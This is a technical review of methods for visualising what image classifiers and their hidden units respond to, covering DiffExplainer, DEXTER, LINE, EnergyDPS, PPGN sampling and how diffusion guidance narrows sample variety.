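Words are discrete, so a gradient can't move "dog" slightly towards "wolf". But a text-to-image model first turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a gradient can adjust those. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, built their method, DiffExplainer, on such adjustable embeddings, known as soft prompts. Let $G(z,t)$ be the image that the model draws from starting noise $z$ and prompt $t$. For a class $c$, they look for

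$$t^*=\arg\min_t\;\mathbb E_z\left[-\log p(y=c\,|\,G(z,t))\right]$$

and for a hidden unit they maximise the average activation instead. Neither objective needs a separate term for plausibility, because the text-to-image model acts as the prior. Each step of the search uses fresh noise, since a prompt that adapts to one noise pattern stops working for others. The gradient also has to pass back through the whole drawing process, so they used a fast type of diffusion model that needs fewer than ten denoising steps.

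Keeping the start of the prompt fixed as "a texture of" or "a shape of" restricts the search to textures or shapes that raise the class score.

For CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet, the search often produced pictures without the object. The images for "bee" showed flowers, those for "flagpole" showed the US flag, and those for "dog sled" showed dogs, snow and trees. DGN-AM, the 2016 search over a generator's codes, still produced images of bees. Pennisi and colleagues conclude that the older generator can hide a classifier's biases. If the classifier labels a picture of flowers "bee", flowers can be enough for that label. But this doesn't show that the classifier scores flowers higher than bees for that class, because the search sometimes gets stuck at a poor solution that depends on its starting point, as Pennisi and colleagues acknowledge.

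They also tried to detect spurious features automatically, using Salient ImageNet. In that dataset, people had judged whether each of the five most important hidden units for a class responds to the object (a core feature) or to something that accompanies it (a spurious one). For each unit, DiffExplainer searched for a prompt that raised both the unit's activation and the class probability. A segmentation model then measured how much of ten generated images the object occupied, and they counted a unit as spurious if the object occupied little of its images.

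The test covered 90 classes of an adversarially robust ResNet-50. Agreement with the human labels was high for classes whose five units were all core or all spurious, and exceeded 80% for animals. It fell to about 50% for classes with a mixture, which is about what guessing would achieve, since these classes had roughly equal numbers of core and spurious units. The method may therefore detect whether a class as a whole depends on context, without telling its units apart. The class term in the objective could contribute, since it is the same for all five units.

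In a separate study, 100 computer science students rated how closely generated images resembled the highlighted parts of real photographs. DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08 out of 5, compared with 2.40 for images from a direct search over pixels.

### How DEXTER chooses real words

A soft prompt usually corresponds to no real word, so nobody can read it. Pennisi and colleagues had tried restricting the search to a single vocabulary word, and *DEXTER* extends this idea to whole phrases. One step of its search works as follows:

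1. The program takes a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a … with … and …". BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, gives every entry in its vocabulary of 30,522 a score for each blank.
2. An adjustable vector of 768 numbers in front of the sentence shifts these scores. The vector is the only thing the search changes.
3. A technique called Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. For the backward pass, it treats the choice as a smooth function of the scores, so a gradient can get through.
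4. A fixed table translates the chosen words into the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Words with no counterpart become zeros, which make useless prompts, so the search learns to avoid them.
5. Stable Diffusion draws an image in four denoising steps, the classifier scores it, and the gradient passes back to the vector.

The activation loss depends on the kind of unit:

$$\ell(n)=\begin{cases}-\log n & \text{for a class, where } n \text{ is its softmax probability}\\ -n & \text{for a hidden unit, where } n \text{ is its activation}\end{cases}$$

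If there are several target units, their losses add up.

This loss alone gave the vector too weak a gradient, so the program also stores, for each blank, the word with the lowest average activation loss so far. A second loss encourages BERT to predict that word. Averaging prevents a bad word from being chosen because of a single image with an unusually low loss. In a run for the class "patio", the first stored words included "head", "book" and "man", and the last included "house", "courtyard", "terrace" and "patio".

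With the second loss, the classifier recognised the target class in 75% of images generated from prompts with several blanks, compared with 12% without it. For prompts with one blank, the figures were 44% and 24%. DEXTER's success may therefore come more from trying words and keeping the good ones than from the gradient through the image.

### Results on 30 classes

The main test of *DEXTER* used the same robust ResNet-50 and 30 Salient ImageNet classes. People had judged all five top units to be spurious for 15 of the classes, including "snorkel", "miniskirt" and "dogsled", and all five to be core for the other 15, including "tiger" and "cello". For each class, Stable Diffusion generated 100 images from each of four kinds of prompt, and the researchers counted how many the classifier assigned to that class.

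| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1% | 86.4% | 64.7% |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 41.2% | 78.5% | 59.9% |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2% | 47.7% | 39.8% |
| DEXTER | 63.0% | 87.9% | 75.4% |

For the core classes, the class name alone works almost as well as the search. Nearly all of DEXTER's advantage is in the spurious classes, where naming the object often isn't enough and the right surroundings help. In this group, the standard deviation across classes is 31 points for DEXTER and 39 for the class name, so 15 classes give only a rough estimate of the advantage. DiffExplainer's low score is not a fair measure of its soft prompts, because this test used captions in their place.

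To check whether the result depends on the starting word, the researchers began some searches with a misleading one, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The average was 76.8%, slightly higher than before. This rules out a strong effect of the starting word, but the associations in BERT and Stable Diffusion could still have a strong effect at every step.

In a user study, 100 online workers compared generated images with the highlighted region of a real photograph and chose the kind of similarity they saw. They chose conceptual similarity, such as meaning and context, more often for DEXTER's images, and similarity in shape, texture and colour more often for DiffExplainer's. They also answered "none" less often for DEXTER. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.032). DEXTER scored 0.94 on an automatic measure of image quality that doesn't involve the classifier, compared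 with 0.89 for DiffExplainer and 0.74 for DGN-AM.

### Finding biases that researchers already know

Stronger evidence comes from datasets with a known bias. In Waterbirds, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water, so a classifier can do well by using the background. In four runs per class, each excluding the words found in earlier runs, DEXTER found no words that name a bird. It found "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. For blond hair in CelebA, where few blond people are men, it found "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

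The researchers then used the words to repair the classifiers. They separated typical cases from exceptions, such as a landbird over water, by using CLIP to compare each dataset image with the words. Finally, they trained the classifiers with a method that protects the worst-performing group.

| Accuracy on the worst group | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7% | 62.6% |
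| Bias-to-Text (words from captions of misclassified photographs) | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| LADDER (a language model's hypotheses about errors) | 89.2% | 92.4% |
| DEXTER | 91.3% | 90.5% |

DEXTER finds the words without photographs, although the repair requires the dataset. Its results are close to those of methods based on the classifier's mistakes on real images, which suggests that the words capture much of the same bias.

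### From images to a written report

To describe a class in writing, DEXTER collects 50 generated images that the classifier assigns to that class. GPT-4o mini, a language model that accepts images, describes each one in a sentence. A second copy receives the class name and the captions, but not the images, and writes a report on which features the classifier appears to use and whether the class is biased. The search takes about ten minutes per class.

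*DEXTER* tested the reports on two classifiers that separate people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One was trained on equal numbers of men and women, and the other on data that overrepresented men in the younger group and women in the older one. The verdicts in all four reports, one for each classifier and age group, were correct. Stable Diffusion and the language model were the same throughout, so the difference between the verdicts probably came from the classifiers, though four reports are a small sample.

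The reasons are less convincing than the verdicts. For the younger group, the report on the skewed classifier lists skin tone and idealised facial features first, and mentions a slight excess of men only third. The report on the older group mentions that there are more women, but also light skin and youthful looks. The online workers rated the reports 4.01 out of 5 on average, but they knew in advance which classifier was biased. The reports also closely resembled those that the same procedure produced from the training photographs, with an average text similarity of 0.90, though part of that similarity may come from the fixed format.

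To check for invented features, the researchers took visual cues from the reports on the 30 classes and added them to the plain prompt with the class name. The share of images that the classifier assigned to the target class rose from 64.7% to 81.1%. It rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. The largest drop was for "rifle", from 85% to 68%, when the prompt also mentioned people in dark clothing.

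This is weaker support than it seems, because a cue can also help Stable Diffusion draw the right object. The classifier recognised none of the images generated from "A picture of a puck", but it recognised 79 out of 100 from the version with ice hockey gameplay. The classifier may rely on the ice and the players, or the extra words may have led Stable Diffusion to draw the right kind of puck.

### Searching without a gradient

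*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) searches without using gradients. The search begins with ten ImageNet class names, five that strongly excite the hidden unit and five random ones. A language model receives the list with its scores and proposes a new concept, a text-to-image model generates five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a broader concept that covers the three with the highest scores. For one unit, the label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting", and then to physical exercise in general.

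Nothing has to be differentiable, so the method works with newer image generators and with networks whose weights are secret, if the unit's activation is available. In a benchmark on generated images, a unit responded more strongly to a picture of its LINE label than to a control picture about 95% of the time, averaged over six networks. This benchmark favours the method because its search maximises activation on generated images. On other images, the correlation between a unit's activation and how well the image matched the label averaged no more than 0.08 for any network. Zaigrajew and colleagues' labels therefore describe something that activates a unit, but account for very little of how its response varies.

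### What prompts cannot reach

In 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a general argument against prompt searches for hidden units. It has four premises:

1. The right explanation of a unit is a whole distribution of images, namely the tilted distribution $q_\beta$, which is the closest to the prior at a given average activation.
2. Each prompt gives one distribution of images, so a prompt search can only choose from the distributions that prompts produce.
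3. A distribution $q$ that reaches the same average activation but differs from $q_\beta$ must be further from the prior.
4. Many hidden units respond to fine visual detail, to something that has no name, or to several unrelated things, so no prompt produces a distribution close to $q_\beta$.

They conclude that a prompt search on such units misses part of what the unit responds to. The third premise follows from the earlier proof about tilted distributions, which gives, for every $q$ with an average activation of at least that of $q_\beta$,

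$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)$$

The last term measures how much worse $q$ is than $q_\beta$. The mathematics doesn't determine its size, which would be zero if some prompt produced exactly $q_\beta$. So the argument depends on the claim that words describe hidden units badly, which only experiments can test. The DEXTER user study gives this claim some support, since images from real words matched on concepts more than on texture or shape.

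The argument also applies more strongly to some methods than to others. Soft prompts don't have to correspond to words, so they can reach more distributions than DEXTER can. A unit that responds to several unrelated things may need several prompts, which LINE's list of high-scoring concepts provides. Class outputs are easier, because classes usually have names and their typical surroundings are easy to describe. Zhou and colleagues accept that prompt methods can succeed on class outputs.

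### Pushing the image directly

Their alternative, EnergyDPS, removes the prompt and guides the sampling with the unit's gradient, taken through the clean-image estimate $\hat x_0$. If $x'_{t-1}$ is the result of an ordinary denoising step, the sampler moves to

$$x_{t-1}=x'_{t-1}+\zeta_t\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_t}s(\hat x_0(x_t))$$

where $s$ is the unit's activation, $\beta$ the guidance strength and $\zeta_t$ a step size. Zhou and colleagues prove that with the exact correction at every noise level, such a sampler would draw from $q_\beta$. EnergyDPS only approximates that correction, but it works for any differentiable score without further training. They also switch the guidance off whenever the activation exceeds a cap, which prevents extreme images but is a further departure from $q_\beta$.

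They tested it on SAE features from an intermediate layer of DINOv3, a vision model that learned without labels. The prior was a diffusion model of ImageNet photographs that takes no class label as input. They compared the method with DiffExplainer and with MACO, which runs a regularised search over the image itself, on 100 random features with high activations. They tuned all three methods to activate each feature about as strongly as the four photographs that activated it most.

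Four people and two AI models then saw four images at a time, without being told which method produced them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was, from 1 (not visible) to 4 (very clear). QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic scores of image quality, and higher is better for both.

| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
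| QualiCLIP | 0.423 | 0.326 | 0.579 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Human rating | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| GPT-5.4 rating | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini rating | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

Every rater gave EnergyDPS the highest average score, though by very different margins. One rater's averages were 2.90 for EnergyDPS and 2.77 for MACO, while another's were 3.57 and 1.02. The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS than for the other methods.

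DiffExplainer reached nearly the same activation as the others, so its soft prompts could excite these features. But raters couldn't see what its images had in common, and in the examples Zhou and colleagues show, the images often differ in content from the photographs that excite the feature most. DEXTER did worse on the one feature for which they report its result, reaching an activation of only 1.4, compared with about 15 for the other methods. This fits the idea that real words restrict the search more than soft prompts do, but a single feature is weak evidence, especially since the search was unstable.

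The ratings measure whether a concept is clear, but not whether the feature represents that concept. The automatic scores are even weaker evidence about the feature. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet prior with a model trained only on faces, the QualiCLIP score fell to 0.479 but was still higher than for MACO or DiffExplainer. Such a model depicts most ImageNet content poorly, so QualiCLIP probably measures how clean a picture looks more than how well it explains the feature. The prompt and image methods also used different diffusion models, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference in their results to the prompt.

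A practical advantage of EnergyDPS is that a researcher can vary the activation level. For one feature, images with lower activations showed green court surfaces and line markings, often without a ball. At higher activations, a tennis ball appeared consistently. Searching only for the maximum would have missed the court and suggested that the feature was a tennis-ball detector. EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image, compared with 217 for DiffExplainer and 48 for MACO.

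### When a text objective overrides the feature

Text can also enter as a second objective beside the unit's activation. To see what this does, Zhou and colleagues added a text-matching score $f$ to EnergyDPS, so that it aimed for

$$q(x)\;\propto\;p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)+\eta f(x)}$$

where $\eta$ sets the weight of the text. The score came from CLIP and measured how well the image matched a detailed description of a great white shark. Across four images, the match rose from 4.2 to 40.8 while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. The content of the pictures changed markedly, although by its activation the feature was equally present in all of them. Replacing the text with a reference photograph had a similar effect, and the images increasingly resembled the photograph.

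DiffExplainer's search for spurious features has the same structure, since it raises a class probability together with a unit's activation. This is reasonable for finding what supports a class, but the resulting image may show more about the class than about the unit. The shark test also limits what can be concluded from matched activations in the comparison with MACO and DiffExplainer. If very different pictures can excite a feature equally, the activation alone doesn't determine what a picture shows, and in EnergyDPS the diffusion prior determines the rest.

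## How varied the samples are

Very different pictures can excite a unit equally, so a few similar samples may give a misleading idea of what a network responds to. Photographs of volcanoes vary, with some showing an eruption at night and others a snowy cone behind a lake. The images that a classifier accepts as "volcano" vary far more, since they include unrecognisable fooling images as well as most of the photographs. A program's samples usually cover only a small part of what the classifier accepts, and may also miss much of what the photographs show.

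If every volcano sample shows a snowy cone under a blue sky, the samples alone don't reveal why. The classifier may give other volcanoes low scores, the prior may produce hardly any others, or the search may have stopped at the first good image it found.

### One cardoon and many

Images of the cardoon, a thistle-like plant, show how the two generator-based methods of 2016 differ. DGN-AM, which adjusts the generator's code to raise the class score, produced close-ups of a plant against a green background, with two or three flowers seen from slightly different angles. Nguyen and colleagues found these images similar in type and range to the nine training photographs that activate the cardoon unit most. Photographs picked at random from the class were much more varied, and the PPGN's samples came closer to those.

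The sameness of DGN-AM's images is therefore partly accurate, since the photographs that most excite the cardoon unit are also alike. Someone who saw only such images would learn what the classifier's ideal cardoon looks like, but not what else it classifies as one.

Nguyen and colleagues ran 10 chains of 200 steps each to show how much the PPGN's images vary within a class. From the 2,000 resulting images, they discarded those with a class probability below 0.97, picked 400 of the rest at random, and grouped them by similarity. The volcanoes were dormant or active, with one peak or two, above scree, forest or glaciers. The smoke ranged from white to black to orange, and the sky from midday blue to black. The pool tables varied in felt colour, lighting and camera angle.

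Neighbouring images in a chain resemble each other, so 400 pictures amount to fewer than 400 independent draws. For several other classes, Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by starting each chain from a random code and showing only its last image. The filter at 0.97 also removes every volcano image that the classifier classifies with lower confidence.

### What the measurements miss

Nguyen and colleagues also compared PPGN samples with real ImageNet photographs and with AC-GAN, an earlier GAN that takes a class label as input.

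| Images | Inception accuracy | Inception score | MS-SSIM (lower is more varied) | Classes more varied than the least varied real class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, 256 × 256 | 76.1% | 210.4 | 0.10 | 999 of 1,000 |
| PPGN, 256 × 256 | 59.6% | 60.6 | 0.23 | 829 of 1,000 |
| PPGN, reduced to 128 × 128 | 54.8% | 47.7 | 0.25 | 770 of 1,000 |
| AC-GAN, 128 × 128 | 10.1% | – | – | 847 of 1,000 |

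By every measure, the PPGN's samples are less realistic or less varied than photographs. Each measure has its own blind spot, however.

Inception accuracy is the share of images that a separate classifier, Inception, assigns to the intended class. It ignores variety altogether. The Inception score uses the same classifier:

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\left(\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\right)$$

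Here $p(y)$ is the average of Inception's probabilities over all the images. The score is high when Inception gives one class a high probability for each image and the set covers many classes. A generator that could only produce one perfect picture per class would get the maximum score of 1,000, nearly five times the score of real photographs.

MS-SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images of the same class at several scales, and equals 1 when they are identical. It measures variety within a class, but not whether the images show anything recognisable. Inception recognised only a tenth of AC-GAN's images, yet AC-GAN passed the diversity threshold for more classes than the PPGN did. The threshold is also low, because it is set by the least varied real class. The other 999 real classes pass by construction, which explains the 999 in the last column, but 171 of the PPGN's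 classes were no more varied than the least varied real class.

Experiments on BigGAN, a photorealistic GAN from 2018, show how badly these scores can mislead. In *A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs*, Li, Mai and colleagues (2019) added so much noise to the codes that tell BigGAN which class to draw that Inception recognised only 36% of the images. Yet the Inception score was 7.67, higher than the 6.49 for real photographs of the same 50 classes. Inception probably assigned the damaged images to many other classes, which raises the score. MS-SSIM did not change. LPIPS, which compares images by the features a neural network extracts from them, fell from 0.61 to 0.49, indicating less variety.

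A search can also score well because the network used to compute the score also guided the search. When Li and colleagues used Inception as the condition network, Inception accuracy was 87%, compared with 70–76% when they used three other classifiers. The FID was also clearly better, but they saw no substantial difference between the pictures.

### Many facets of a hidden unit

For a hidden unit, the range of samples can matter more than the best one, because units often respond to several kinds of image. Researchers call trying to show all of these kinds multifaceted feature visualisation. Earlier methods produced either one type of image per unit or a wider range of poor images.

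Nguyen and colleagues applied the volcano protocol, with the same chains and filter, to two units in AlexNet's fifth layer. The images for unit 196, the face unit, included house fronts as well as human faces. The faces appeared from different angles, with and without hats, and one image showed only something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. The images for unit 243, which earlier work had identified as a text detector, were also much more varied than those from previous methods.

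The house fronts show that unit 196 can respond to houses as well as faces. Anyone who looked only at the top few images would have thought "face detector" was the right label and missed this. The filter makes the finding more credible, since every image that passed it excited unit 196 far more than the other units at the same position. But the images don't show how often the unit responds to houses rather than faces. Measuring that would require a sampler that produces each kind of image in the right proportion.

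### Does a PPGN sample or climb?

Nguyen and colleagues describe the PPGN as an approximate sampler and note that setting its step sizes separately amounts to changing the temperature of the distribution, which makes it sharper or flatter. They do not report how much sharper the distribution becomes, but one can calculate this from their settings. The calculation assumes that the steps are small, that the autoencoder's correction is the exact prior gradient, that the added noise is the only randomness, and that the chain runs long enough for its starting point to stop affecting the samples.

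A Langevin chain with noise of size $\epsilon_3$ gives the gradient of its target's log-density a weight of $\epsilon_3^2/2$. In PPGN-h, the variant with a separate autoencoder for codes, the training noise has a variance of 1, so the prior gradient has the weight $\epsilon_1$ and the class gradient the weight $\epsilon_2$. Matching the terms gives the distribution that the chain settles on:

$$\pi(h)\;\propto\;p(h)^{2\epsilon_1/\epsilon_3^2}\;p(y=c\,|\,G(h))^{2\epsilon_2/\epsilon_3^2}$$

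Bayes' theorem gives the prior and the class probability an exponent of 1 each. PPGN-h's settings of $(10^{-5},1,10^{-5})$ make these exponents $2\times10^5$ and $2\times10^{10}$, so the chain does almost nothing but move toward codes with higher probability under its target. With an exponent of 200,000, a code whose prior density is 0.01% lower than another's is sampled about two billionths as often. For the class probability, a relative difference of one part in a billion has the same effect.

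The extreme values seem to come from a rescaling. Nguyen and colleagues wanted more stable samples, so they reduced both $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_3$ to $10^{-5}$. But the exponent depends on $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_3^2$, so dividing $\epsilon_1$ by 100,000 keeps the distribution the same only if the noise, $\epsilon_3$, is divided by about 316.

PPGN-x, which works on pixels, comes much closer to being a sampler. Its training noise has a variance of about 655, and the same calculation gives exponents of 2 and about 305, though its steps are too large for the formula to be accurate. But its images were blurry and its chain moved slowly, so being closer to the theory did not by itself produce variety.

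PPGN-h's samples were no more varied than DGN-AM's, which fits the calculation. The best variant, the noiseless one, is harder to explain. Its chain has almost no noise, so it should stop at a peak if it is climbing a fixed function. It does stop without the prior term, but with the term it keeps moving. The most likely explanation is that the correction $E(G(h))-h$ is not the gradient of any function, so the chain has no fixed function to climb and can keep moving indefinitely without noise.

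The noiseless PPGN is neither a proper sampler nor a plain optimiser. If 30% of its volcano images show an eruption, that figure is weak evidence of the share of eruptions in $p(h)\,p(y=c\,|\,G(h))$.

### Fresh noise instead of a long chain

Li and colleagues found a way to get variety without a chain. BigGAN takes two inputs, a class embedding of 128 numbers that determines what it draws, and 140 random numbers that determine things like pose. Instead of searching for one image, they searched for an embedding $e$ that works for any random input $z$:

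$$\max_e\;\mathbb E_z\left[\log p(y=c\,|\,G(e,z))\right]$$

The search runs once per class, in 200 steps. After that, every new $z$ gives an independent image.

They chose the 50 ImageNet classes for which BigGAN's own images were the least varied. Its nematodes, for example, were mostly green worms on black, and its window screens were unrecognisable patterns. With new embeddings, the same generator produced recognisable window screens, and daisies on brown soil instead of green grass, so only the original embeddings had kept it from producing such images before.

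| 50 classes | MS-SSIM (lower is more varied) | LPIPS (higher is more varied) | Inception accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.43 | 0.70 | 90% | – |
| BigGAN | 0.46 | 0.61 | 87% | 24.3 |
| New embeddings near the originals, average | 0.44 | 0.63 | 74% | 38.4 |

Li and colleagues estimate that the method closed about half the gap in variety between BigGAN and real photographs. On these rounded figures, it closed two thirds of the gap in MS-SSIM and under a quarter of the gap in LPIPS, and the images became less realistic by both automatic measures. The 52 participants in a survey judged the new images more favorably, rating them more varied for 42 of the 50 classes and more realistic for 22. However, the researchers had first picked the best of 20 embeddings per class by eye.

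Simpler remedies did not work. Adding a little noise to the embedding changed almost nothing, and adding more ruined the images. Adding a term that rewards differences between images increased variety a little but reduced realism more.

Li and colleagues got samples that looked much the same with AlexNet, Inception, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robust ResNet-50, which is discouraging for someone studying a classifier. Either the four networks learned very similar things about the classes, or BigGAN determines most of what the images show.

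### How guidance strength changes the mix

Changing the guidance strength changes the mix of images, even with a perfect sampler. Suppose the prior produces two kinds of volcano equally often, and the classifier gives one kind a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.6. At strength $\beta$, a perfect sampler draws them in the ratio $0.9^\beta:0.6^\beta$, or $1.5^\beta$ to 1. The split is 60:40 at strength 1, 77:23 at strength 3, and about 98:2 at strength 10. The classifier would still label the rarer kind a volcano, but someone looking at 20 samples may never see one. The PPGN's filter, which has a threshold of 0.97, would discard both kinds.

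With a perfect sampler, variety disappears only where the classifier has a preference. For example, if half of each kind of volcano has a night sky, and the classifier gives the same probability day or night, half of the samples show a night sky at any strength. One could therefore learn about the classifier from which features go missing. This doesn't hold for guided diffusion models, which can lose variety even where the classifier has no preference.

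### Guided diffusion narrows the samples in its own way

The trade-off between strength and variety has been known since classifier guidance began. Dhariwal and Nichol varied the strength in 2021, and Ho and Salimans did the same a year later for guidance without a classifier. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that the FID was best at low strengths, while the Inception score kept rising. This is expected, because the FID gets worse when variety is lost and the Inception score barely changes. Newer measures also show the loss. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) raised the strength from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and both recall and the Vendi score fell. Recall estimates how much of the range of real images the samples cover, and the Vendi score estimates how many distinct images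 a set contains.

Guided diffusion generally doesn't sample from the prior times a power of the class probability, and the difference can be large. The usual explanation, given in the volcano example, is that guidance samples from this distribution, which favours the most common kinds of image. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) still describes guidance as approximately doing so.

Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, demonstrate this with two classes that don't overlap. Strong guidance crowds the samples at the edge of the chosen class furthest from the other one, even though every image in the chosen class has a class probability of exactly 1, which stays the same when raised to any power. This happens because the class probability is flat only for finished images. A noisy image could belong to either class, so its gradient points away from the other class,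 and strong guidance amplifies that push. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that for two classes on separate intervals of a line, nearly all samples end up close to the outer edge as the guidance strength grows.

They proved a similar result for two overlapping bell curves, $N(1,1)$ for the chosen class and $N(-1,1)$ for the other. When the guidance strength is $1+w$ and $w$ is large, nearly all samples lie above $\sqrt w$. For $w=100$, solving their equation from a starting value of zero gives a sample near 10, nine standard deviations above the class average. The distribution that guidance is supposed to sample from peaks near 2.5.

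These results assume perfect networks. Chidambaram and colleagues show that with any error, there are cases in which strong enough guidance sends most samples entirely outside the data. The sampling path first swings beyond the edge of the class and then returns, but small errors in that outer region, where the network had little training data, can prevent the return. This may be why very strong guidance distorts images. The researchers suggest using the highest strength at which the path doesn't swing out and back.

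It is less clear how far this carries over to ImageNet. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) extends the analysis to many classes in many dimensions and finds that samples crowd at the edge only for "surface" classes. With two classes on a line, both are surface classes. The mismatch with the intended distribution seems more general, since *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) finds it at every positive guidance strength in models that fill in masked symbols instead of removing Gaussian noise.

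Other proofs confirm parts of the trade-off. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) models each class as a single Gaussian cluster. If the cluster centres are far enough from being aligned, guidance never lowers the probability of the target class. It also never raises the samples' entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, though that proof covers only samplers that add no fresh noise. The paper's exception is a row of three clusters with the middle one as the target. With strong guidance and steps of finite size, the samples overshoot the centre and split into two groups, which a variety score might count as an improvement.

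*Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* (Li and Jiao, 2025) proves a weaker result for data distributions of any shape. Guidance reduces the proportion of samples with a poor class probability, but doesn't necessarily improve every sample.

### When the rare kinds disappear

A class with a single cluster can't lose a whole kind of image, such as volcanoes at night. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, therefore modelled each class as several clusters, some more common than others. They found that guidance acts differently in three stages of sampling:

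1. While the noise is strong, it hides the separate clusters, and guidance pulls every sample towards an exaggerated version of the class average. This average lies closer to the common clusters.
2. As the noise fades, each sample settles into a cluster. Guidance hardly affects the choice at this point. The rare cluster still attracts any sample close enough to it, but after the first stage few are.
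3. At the end, guidance squeezes the samples within each cluster together, and fine differences disappear.

On this account, a night-time eruption is ruled out before the picture shows anything recognisable. Experiments with large image models supported this. Strong guidance reduced the range of images when applied early in sampling and made fine details more alike when applied late. Varying the strength during sampling improved both quality and variety.

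Koulischer, Handke and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models*, adjust the guidance strength for each sample. While an image forms, their method estimates how well it already fits the class and raises the strength only if the fit is poor. An image becoming an unusual but clear volcano would get little extra guidance. On ImageNet, the method did significantly better than a constant strength and about as well as guidance restricted to the middle of the process.

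Pfrommer and colleagues derived an exact formula for one case with several clusters. They assume that the model without a class label is cruder than the one with it, so they represent it by a single Gaussian and the class by clusters at equal distances from its centre. Guidance at strength $\gamma$ then does two things. It moves each cluster $\gamma$ times as far from the centre, which exaggerates its features, and it multiplies the density of each image by a factor proportional to

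$$\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma-1}{2\gamma}\,\|u\|^2\right)$$

where $u$ is the starting noise that leads to the image, measured relative to the spread of the clusters. The factor is largest for the image that grows from no noise at all, a kind of prototype of the class. Samples therefore concentrate around the prototype. But the fraction in front of $\|u\|^2$ never exceeds one half, and a further proof confirms that the concentration has a limit however strong the guidance.

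This is compatible with the drift to the edge that Chidambaram and colleagues found, since the clusters can move outward while the balance between them shifts towards the prototype. The formula requires the single Gaussian to have the same spread as each cluster. Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because the single Gaussian should be much wider. They also tested the prediction on FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model, using prompts whose images split almost evenly between two types without extra guidance, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. As the guidance strength increased, a growing share of the images generated from 512 fixed starting points were of the prototype's type, but some images of the other type remained even at high strength.

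Most of these results concern guidance without a separate classifier. Wu and colleagues note that, with perfect networks, guidance with and without a separate classifier is the same algorithm. A sampler that applies an existing classifier to estimates of the clean image adds errors that none of these proofs cover. In either case, when every guided sample of a llama faces left, the cause may be the sampling procedure, and the classifier may score left-facing and right-facing llamas equally.

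## When an image shows what the classifier uses

If every llama sample has a fence behind it, the fence may come from the classifier or from the generator. We can't tell which by counting fences, so we need a definition of what a classifier uses that doesn't depend on how often something appears in the samples.

### What counts as a decision feature

Take an image $x$ with some property, such as a fence, and let $x'$ be the same image without it and otherwise unchanged. The property is a decision feature for class $c$ in that image if the class score differs between the two:

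$$\Delta_c=S_c(x)-S_c(x')\neq 0$$

A positive $\Delta_c$ means the property raises $S_c$. A fence could affect the score for a distant llama but not for a close-up, so a claim about the whole class needs an average over many images. $\Delta_c$ also depends on what replaces the fence and on whether $S_c$ is a logit or a probability.

Decision features are easy to confuse with other kinds of content. In the table, $l_c$ is the logit of the class and $l_r$ is the logit of its nearest rival.

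| Kind of content | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| Decision feature | Changing it alone changes $S_c$ |
| Typical content | It appears more often in photographs of the class than in others |
| Content from the prior | The generator draws it with the object, whatever the classifier |
| Distinguishing feature | Changing it alone changes $l_c-l_r$ |

Grass is typical around a lawn mower, and a generator trained on photographs will tend to draw it, but neither fact makes grass a decision feature. A decision feature needn't be enough to produce the class by itself. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) calls a spurious feature "harmful" only if it is enough, so that the classifier predicts the class when the object is absent. The opposite failure also occurs, as when a classifier fails to recognize a cow on a beach because there is no grass.

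### Two elephants

In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues noticed that their generator produced almost the same image for some pairs of classes, such as "Indian elephant" and "African elephant", when they maximised each class's logit. The training photographs that most activated the two classes' units were just as hard to tell apart, so the generated images were probably accurate. Other pairs differed slightly. Bullfrogs had darker, rougher skin than tree frogs, and impalas had longer horns and yellower coats than hartebeest, in both the photographs and the generated images.

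Maximising the softmax probability instead gave distinct patterns for the two elephants. The algebra explains why. Suppose the classifier is already sure that the picture shows one of the two elephants, with probabilities $s_A$ for African and $1-s_A$ for Indian. The log-softmax gradient then reduces to

$$\nabla\log s_A=(1-s_A)\left(\nabla l_A-\nabla l_I\right)$$

A trunk that raises the logits of both elephant classes equally does not change their relative probability, so only features that distinguish the two remain useful. Early in the search, when a thousand classes are about equally probable, a trunk still helps because it separates elephants from everything else.

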